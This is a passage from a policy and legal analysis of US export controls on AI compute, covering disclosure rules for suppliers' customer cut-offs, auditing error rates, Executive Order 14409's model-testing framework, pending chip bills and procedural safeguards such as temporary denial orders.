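A report on compute could avoid some of these problems by setting a counting rule for each figure in advance. The table uses invented figures to show what a large supplier might publish for one year.

| What the supplier reports | Example | Counting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-offs by legal basis | 400: 250 under an export rule, 10 under a government letter, 140 under the supplier's own terms | Include every cut-off based on ownership, nationality or location |
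| Informal official requests to cut off a customer | 45 received, 15 refused | Include telephone calls and meetings |
| Cut-offs after an official contact about the customer | 30 | Include any contact in the previous 90 days, whatever reason the supplier gave |
| Notice with reasons | 290 within 24 hours, 70 later, 40 never | A message that mentions only a "compliance review" does not count |
| Time to a final decision | Median 9 days; one in ten over 40 days | Measure from suspension to restoration or termination |
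| Appeals and reversals | 60 appeals, 24 reversals | List reversals by default separately |

The rule about the previous 90 days addresses a problem that defeated the plaintiffs in *Murthy*, who could not show which restrictions officials had caused. A supplier that drops a customer after an official calls will often cite its own terms, and may honestly believe that it would have acted anyway. The rule only requires it to decide whether an official had been in touch, not what caused the cut-off, so the figure will include some cut-offs that officials did not cause.

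To produce this disclosure, the supplier needs a log of official contacts. Amazon already keeps something similar for its European shop. Its catalogue of data for researchers, *Data access contact information*, lists the date of each contact from an authority, the country, and whether the authority wanted a product taken down or only wanted information. A compute supplier would also record the official's name and department, the customer, and any legal power the official cited. For the call about the start-up, it would record that the official cited no legal power.

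The supplier would publish only the totals from this log, but a court could order it to produce an entry, which the start-up could use to prove that the call took place. Officials might then call less often or choose their words more carefully, and some useful warnings might be lost. But an official with a real warning could still give it and let the supplier log the call. If the Commerce Department had to keep a matching log, its inspector general could look for calls that appear in only one of the two.

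### Why neither 40% nor 6% is the error rate

Of this supplier's 400 cut-offs, 60 were appealed and 24 were reversed. Critics would put its error rate at 40%, the share of appeals that succeeded, while the supplier would put it at 6%, the share of all cut-offs that were reversed.

Suppose every appeal was decided correctly. Then 24 of the cut-offs were mistakes and 36 were justified, but nobody has checked the other 340. The share of all cut-offs that were mistakes could be anywhere from 6%, if all 340 were justified, to 91%, if none were. The appeals don't narrow this range, because the customers who appeal are not a random sample. Even a front company may appeal in order to look innocent.

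A reversal does not always mean that a mistake occurred. European platforms overturned 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users contested over two years, according to Commission figures that Agence Europe reported in February 2026. This is good evidence that appeals help users, but the rate covers only contested decisions. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that hears such disputes, decides many cases in the user's favour by default because the platform never sends it the content in question, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). A supplier could likewise restore a customer's access because it had lost the file or because the customer was valuable.

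An auditor can estimate the rate by picking 100 of the 340 unappealed cut-offs at random. Suppose 15 turn out to be unjustified. That suggests 15% of the 340, or 51, to which the auditor adds the 24 from the appeals:

(24 + 51) / 400 = 18.75%

With a sample of this size, the margin of error is about five percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between 14% and 24%. If the auditor instead drew the 100 files from all 400 cut-offs and ignored the appeal outcomes, the margin would be nearly seven points. The auditor should also recheck some of the 60 appeals, since the calculation assumes their outcomes were right.

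The auditor must look beyond the supplier's files. The supplier's file on the start-up would contain an ownership record that appears to show a Chinese parent, so an auditor who read only that file would approve the suspension. Nobody would find the mistake without asking for the share register.

### Small numbers and the case for delay

Few customers rent enough chips to cross the November rule's threshold, so even anonymous figures can identify them. If a supplier reported suspending one large customer in Jakarta in March, competitors and investors could probably guess which one. A company suspended by mistake would then also have to explain itself in public.

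Statistical offices deal with this by combining categories and hiding small counts. The supplier could do the same by publishing yearly totals, grouping several countries, and replacing any figure below five with a dash. It would also have to hide a second figure, because if the total is 400 and the two visible categories are 250 and 147, readers can work out that the hidden one is three.

Ranges are too imprecise for these figures. Microsoft reports national-security demands in ranges 500 wide. In ranges that wide, the supplier's 400 cut-offs, 60 appeals and 24 reversals would all appear as 0–499, as would the figures of a supplier that had never cut anyone off. Ranges of ten would be better, but 60–69 appeals and 20–29 reversals could still mean that anywhere from 29% to 48% of appeals succeeded.

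Security officials could argue, as the government did successfully in *Twitter*, that detailed figures would help adversaries choose which services to use. A foreign military that uses front companies already knows which of its own accounts a supplier has suspended. But if it also knew that suspensions were rare at one supplier or in one country, it could open its next account there. This is a good reason not to publish figures for each supplier in each country, at least while they are recent. It is a much weaker objection to publishing an industry-wide total after six months, along with the number of appeals and the audited error rate.

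The unpublished detail could go to BIS and to Congress. ECRA already lets the chair or senior minority member of a responsible congressional committee obtain confidential licensing information. The committee can release that information if its members decide that secrecy is against the national interest.

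## Legislative and public control over the rules

Congressional committees can read BIS's confidential licensing files, but Congress has had little part in choosing the restrictions that suppliers apply. ECRA gave the executive broad power over exports in 2018, and officials have since decided which chips, customers and data centres to restrict. Congress may take back some of those decisions in this year's defence bill.

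### Comments after the fact

An American agency normally has to consider public comments before a rule takes effect. An interim final rule takes effect first, and the agency then asks for comments and may amend it. Most agencies need a good reason to issue one, such as an emergency. BIS does not, because ECRA exempts it from the APA's rulemaking procedure. ECRA also exempts it from ordinary court review.

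The November rule took effect four days after BIS released it, and the public can comment until January 19, 2027. Data centres already serving Chinese customers must have a licence only 29 days later, so BIS has little time to read the comments and decide, for example, whether the threshold applies to each customer or to all of them together. Operators cannot wait for the answer because they have to apply for a licence or drop customers well before the deadline.

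Agencies sometimes ignore comments that arrive after a rule is in force. In 2012 the US Government Accountability Office examined 77 major rules on which agencies had asked for comments only after issuing them. In 26 cases, the agency had neither answered the comments nor issued a follow-up rule. BIS took a year to answer the comments on its first big set of chip controls, from October 2022.

BIS can also reverse itself quickly. In September 2025 it extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organisations, again through an interim final rule. Six weeks later, after a trade truce with China, it suspended the change for one year (Bureau of Industry and Security, *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2025). A supplier that had already dropped customers to comply had no duty to take them back.

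Although ECRA puts Commerce in charge of these controls, BIS announced that the November rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. Comments on the rule still go to BIS, so a company that objects to the threshold has to persuade an agency that did not choose it. The council's staff seldom testify to Congress, and a federal appeals court held in 1996 that FOIA does not cover the council's records.

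A president may coordinate his departments, and voters can hold him responsible for all of them. BIS's candour helps them do so, because the public rarely learns who drafted an export rule. But a supplier or customer with a technical objection needs to reach someone who can change the text, and an election every four years is a poor substitute for that access.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the order behind the unpublished testing framework, on June 2, 2026. It concerns AI models rather than compute, but its design is relevant here because officials could use the same method on suppliers.

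Under the executive order, a developer first asks the government whether its new model is covered. The National Security Agency tests the model's hacking abilities against a classified benchmark and may designate it a "covered frontier model". The developer then gives the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier*. The order does not define a trusted partner or limit how long a model may be available only to trusted partners.

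Section 3(c) of the White House AI order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", as quoted in NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026). The center pointed out that the order nevertheless creates a government test for dangerous models, which a mandatory system would need. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics welcomed the voluntary approach, but warned in ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) that the review could become a de facto gatekeeper that favours established companies.

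Adam Conner thinks this has happened. His *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the progressive Center for American Progress, starts with the shutdown of Anthropic's models ten days after the order. On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to start that way. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the conservative Foundation for American Innovation, also called the result an involuntary licensing regime on the day of OpenAI's limited release.

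The letter to Anthropic is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because Commerce sent it under export law and not under the framework. The GPT-5.6 launch is better evidence. OpenAI publicly said that it had wanted an open launch, and it held back because officials asked. It may have had its own reasons to agree, including its government contracts, but it had also just seen what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI could have challenged an agency's decision to refuse it a licence, but because it had agreed to a request, it had no such decision to challenge.

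Officials could set up a similar programme that asks large suppliers to screen certain customers voluntarily. Every supplier that joined would know that the same government decides its export licences.

### Heath's chokepoint state

Heath, a legal scholar, sees the order as an example of a wider way of governing. His Just Security article, *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, takes the idea of a chokepoint from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who studied how powerful states control others' access to crucial points in networks such as payment systems. Heath argues that the Trump administration increasingly organises its work around chokepoints, using them to reward allies, punish enemies and set rules without the usual procedures.

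Large companies may like this arrangement. A firm confident of its access to the White House can gain more by influencing officials than from a comprehensive statute, and the trusted-partner label helps it keep out competitors. Under the order, the Treasury and other agencies design the framework with AI developers, and the order mentions no other group. Heath notes that within a day, one law firm advised its clients to approach agencies early to improve their chances of trusted-partner status.

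Compute is an even clearer chokepoint than early access to a model, and parts of the November rule fit Heath's account. A Malaysian cloud company now needs a licence for advanced chips that an American competitor can install nearby without one. BIS has a security reason for the difference, but the exemption also helps the companies that already own most of the world's compute. Other parts fit badly, because the rule costs American chipmakers and suppliers Chinese business, and BIS published the rule's text, which makes it easier to challenge than a favour arranged in private.

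Heath, writing before the letter to Anthropic, expected courts to stop any compulsory permit system without a plausible statutory basis. Commerce then relied on ECRA, and the case ended before a court could decide whether that statute provided one.

### The case for executive discretion

Officials can answer that their opponents study the rules and adapt to them. In October 2022 BIS restricted chips partly by how fast they exchange data with one another. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which exchanged data slowly enough to be sold legally in China, and BIS needed another rule a year later to stop those sales. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s. If BIS had needed an act of Congress to close the gap, the legal sales would probably have continued for much longer.

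Congress would also struggle to keep numerical limits up to date, because chips keep getting faster and a chip count fixed in a statute would soon represent much more computing power than lawmakers intended. Some of the relevant facts come from intelligence that officials cannot discuss in an open hearing. Even supporters of strict AI regulation worry about delay. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) propose requiring government approval before developers release dangerous models, but they fear that ordinary administrative procedure may be too slow for such approvals.

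This is a good argument for letting an agency set thresholds and act before it explains itself, but it is a less convincing account of what happened with remote access. Commerce knew about the problem by January 2024, when it proposed identity checks for cloud customers, and the House passed a bill on it two years later. BIS acted only in November 2026. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) described the BIS rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang of Nvidia. After taking that long, BIS could have allowed 60 days for comments on the less urgent parts, such as the definition of a linked data centre.

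The need for speed also does not justify leaving a restriction without an end date, or letting BIS ignore comments once the rule is in force.

### Bills in the defence package

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would add remote access to the activities that ECRA lets Commerce control. BIS could then regulate chip rentals directly, apparently including rentals of chips in Ohio to a foreign customer who uses them from abroad. Because this power would come from ECRA, ECRA's exemption from ordinary court review would apply unless Congress provided otherwise.

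Lawmakers were pressing for at least four chip bills by mid-November, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). The bills' best chance of passing is the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move in July to add three of the measures to it. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the Act and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

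On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His approval was the last one congressional leaders needed, and they expected to release the package within days, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). As of December 4, none of the measures had become law. Nvidia and the White House got a similar measure removed from the defence bill in 2025.

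| Bill | What it would do | Limits and checks |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern; also address remote access in overseas data centres | Ban lasts at least 18 months; Congress gets 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips |
| Chip Security Act | Make Commerce require location tracking or stock checks for advanced chips abroad | Commerce must act within a year, after consulting three other departments |
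| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of machines that make advanced chips | Allied countries get 150 days to match US controls |

The 18 months set a minimum length for the ban but no end date. The 30-day window also gives Congress less power to block a licence than it seems to. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot overrule an executive decision by its own vote alone. It has to pass a measure that the president can veto, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Congress has long had a similar window for large arms sales. In 2019 it passed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed all three and the Senate could not override him. The window would still force officials to tell Congress about a licence in time for a public debate.

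The reported terms would let Congress object when Commerce grants a licence, but they include no such check when Commerce refuses one, sends a letter or leaves a supplier to drop the wrong customer. Lawmakers who fear that BIS is too lenient with China have little reason to ask for a check in those cases.

The Chip Security Act would affect suppliers most directly. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would let Commerce choose among several mechanisms, including software that checks a chip's location and "periodic on-site audits". The chosen mechanism would only have to work "to the maximum extent practicable". Rehman objects that a data centre could move smuggled chips before a scheduled audit, and wants random inspections. Neither kind of check would show who is renting the chips remotely.

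On November 30, before the vote on the bill, Nvidia announced that specialised cloud companies outside the United States would have to adopt its tracking software, Faisal reports. Those companies will have to comply even if the bill fails, because the requirement comes from Nvidia.

Legislation on AI models has moved more slowly. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. Leading AI executives instead signed an accord on model safety with Trump on September 29.

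### Major questions

If Congress passes nothing, officials will keep stretching older statutes. The major questions doctrine limits how far they can go. Under *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency that claims a power of vast economic and political significance needs clear authorisation from Congress, and a vague or rarely used phrase is not enough. Mark and Scher conclude that, under the doctrine, government approval of AI models would require a new statute. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that the Court has left only a narrow path for regulating models whose weights anyone can download.

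BIS has fairly secure legal authority for the November rule. Congress plainly let it control chip exports, and export rules have long depended on who will use an item and for what. Its authority would be much weaker if it treated the use of a chip in Ohio as an export, as Commerce did with the use of Anthropic's models. That reading could require licenses for most of the American cloud industry's foreign business, and BIS had rejected something close to it in its 2009 and 2014 advice.

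The government would argue that the major questions doctrine does not apply to national security. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held, six to three, that the president could not use the emergency powers act to impose tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts relied partly on the doctrine, but only two other justices joined him on that point. The other three in the majority thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough, and the dissenters would not have applied the doctrine to foreign affairs. A court could therefore reject an aggressive reading of ECRA without deciding whether the doctrine covers export controls.

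*Changji* creates a further problem for customers. Under that decision, a challenger loses unless Congress clearly withheld the power, whereas under the major questions doctrine the government loses unless Congress clearly granted it. If ECRA is unclear about remote access, the two tests produce different winners, and no court has decided which test prevails when a customer challenges an export control. A supplier that refused to comply and then contested the penalty might find it easier to raise the issue, but few would take that risk for one customer.

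The Remote Access Security Act would resolve most of these doubts in BIS's favour. Until it becomes law, challengers can cite the bill as a sign that BIS lacks the power, as Mayer Brown did. But legislators also pass bills to confirm a power that an agency may already have, so a judge should not give that argument much weight.

### *Freedman v. Maryland*

Courts have more experience with licensing speech than with licensing compute. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) accepts that weights may not be speech but argues that any system for licensing them should still include First Amendment protections. The Supreme Court set out the classic protections for a licensing system in a film censorship case.

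Maryland required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without submitting it, although the state agreed that the board would have approved it. If the board banned a film, the exhibitor had to go to court and prove the censors wrong, and nothing limited how long that might take. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck the system down. It held that the censor must go to court and prove that the film was unprotected, and that the court must decide promptly. Any ban before that decision could last only for a short, specified period and could only preserve the status quo. The justices mentioned a New York procedure under which a judge held a trial within a day and ruled within two more.

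If Congress applied this to "is informed" letters, BIS could tell a supplier to suspend the start-up, but within a few days it would have to show a judge evidence that the start-up had a Chinese parent. Under the usual civil standard, BIS would have to show that its claim was more than 50% likely to be true. The supplier in the earlier example had reason to drop a customer at a probability of 0.7%. BIS would be unlikely to go to court with a misread ownership record if it had to meet the higher standard.

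The Constitution probably does not require any of this for compute. The Court has relaxed the *Freedman* rules for licences that don't depend on what a person wants to say, such as permits for events in a park, and BIS's decision depends on who owns the start-up. Security officials would also object that a judge who requires a probability above 50% may lift the restriction on a customer with a 40% chance of working for a foreign military. Congress could meet that objection by setting a lower standard of proof, such as reasonable grounds, while keeping the burden of proof on BIS.

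### Terms for a statute

Rozenshtein, who analysed the shutdown of Anthropic's models, has called for a statutory framework for restricting models. *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?* makes a similar proposal, although it opposes licensing in general, which suggests the idea has support well beyond those who want more regulation. Conner would let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Vagle's proposal concerns model weights. None of the four proposals was designed for compute restrictions, where the company that receives the order is usually not its target.

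BIS already has a better model in its own rules, the temporary denial order. If BIS believes that a company is about to violate export law, the assistant secretary for export enforcement can sign, without a prior hearing, an order that bars the company from exports. BIS must identify the expected violation in the order and explain why there was no time for a hearing. It publishes the order, which expires after 180 days unless BIS renews it. The company can appeal to an administrative law judge, who has ten working days to recommend a decision, and the head of BIS then has five working days to decide.

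| | Written for | Grounds | Who signs | Time limit | Who must make the case | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is informed" letter | Exports | Broad categories of risk | A BIS or Commerce official | None | The exporter, when it applies for a licence | Almost none in court |
| Temporary denial order | Exports | An imminent violation | A named senior official | 180 days, renewable | BIS | Internal appeal in about three weeks |
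| *Freedman* | Films | Speech the Constitution does not protect | The censor | A short, specified period | The government | Prompt decision by a court |
| Center for American Progress | Models | Clear requirements set by Congress | Not specified | Temporary, length not specified | Not specified | Courts, and perhaps Congress |
| *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?* | Models | Clear standards set by Congress | Civilian authorities | Not specified | Not specified | Transparent procedures, not specified further |

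A letter to a supplier could follow the procedure for a denial order, except that the customer would need a copy and a right to appeal, because the supplier may not want to appeal. A named signature is the easiest of these terms to add, but it achieves little alone. Lutnick signed the June letter to Anthropic himself and still did not disclose his evidence.

Time limits are more useful on individual orders than on whole statutes. The export law that preceded ECRA expired in August 2001, and Congress did not replace it until 2018. In the meantime, presidents kept the export regulations in force by renewing a declared emergency every year. But if a restriction on one customer lapses after 30 days, an official has to look at that customer's file again.

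Congress has the most influence over these terms before it grants power over remote access. Once BIS has clear authority to decide who may rent chips, the administration will have little reason to accept conditions on that authority, and a president could veto a later bill that imposed them.
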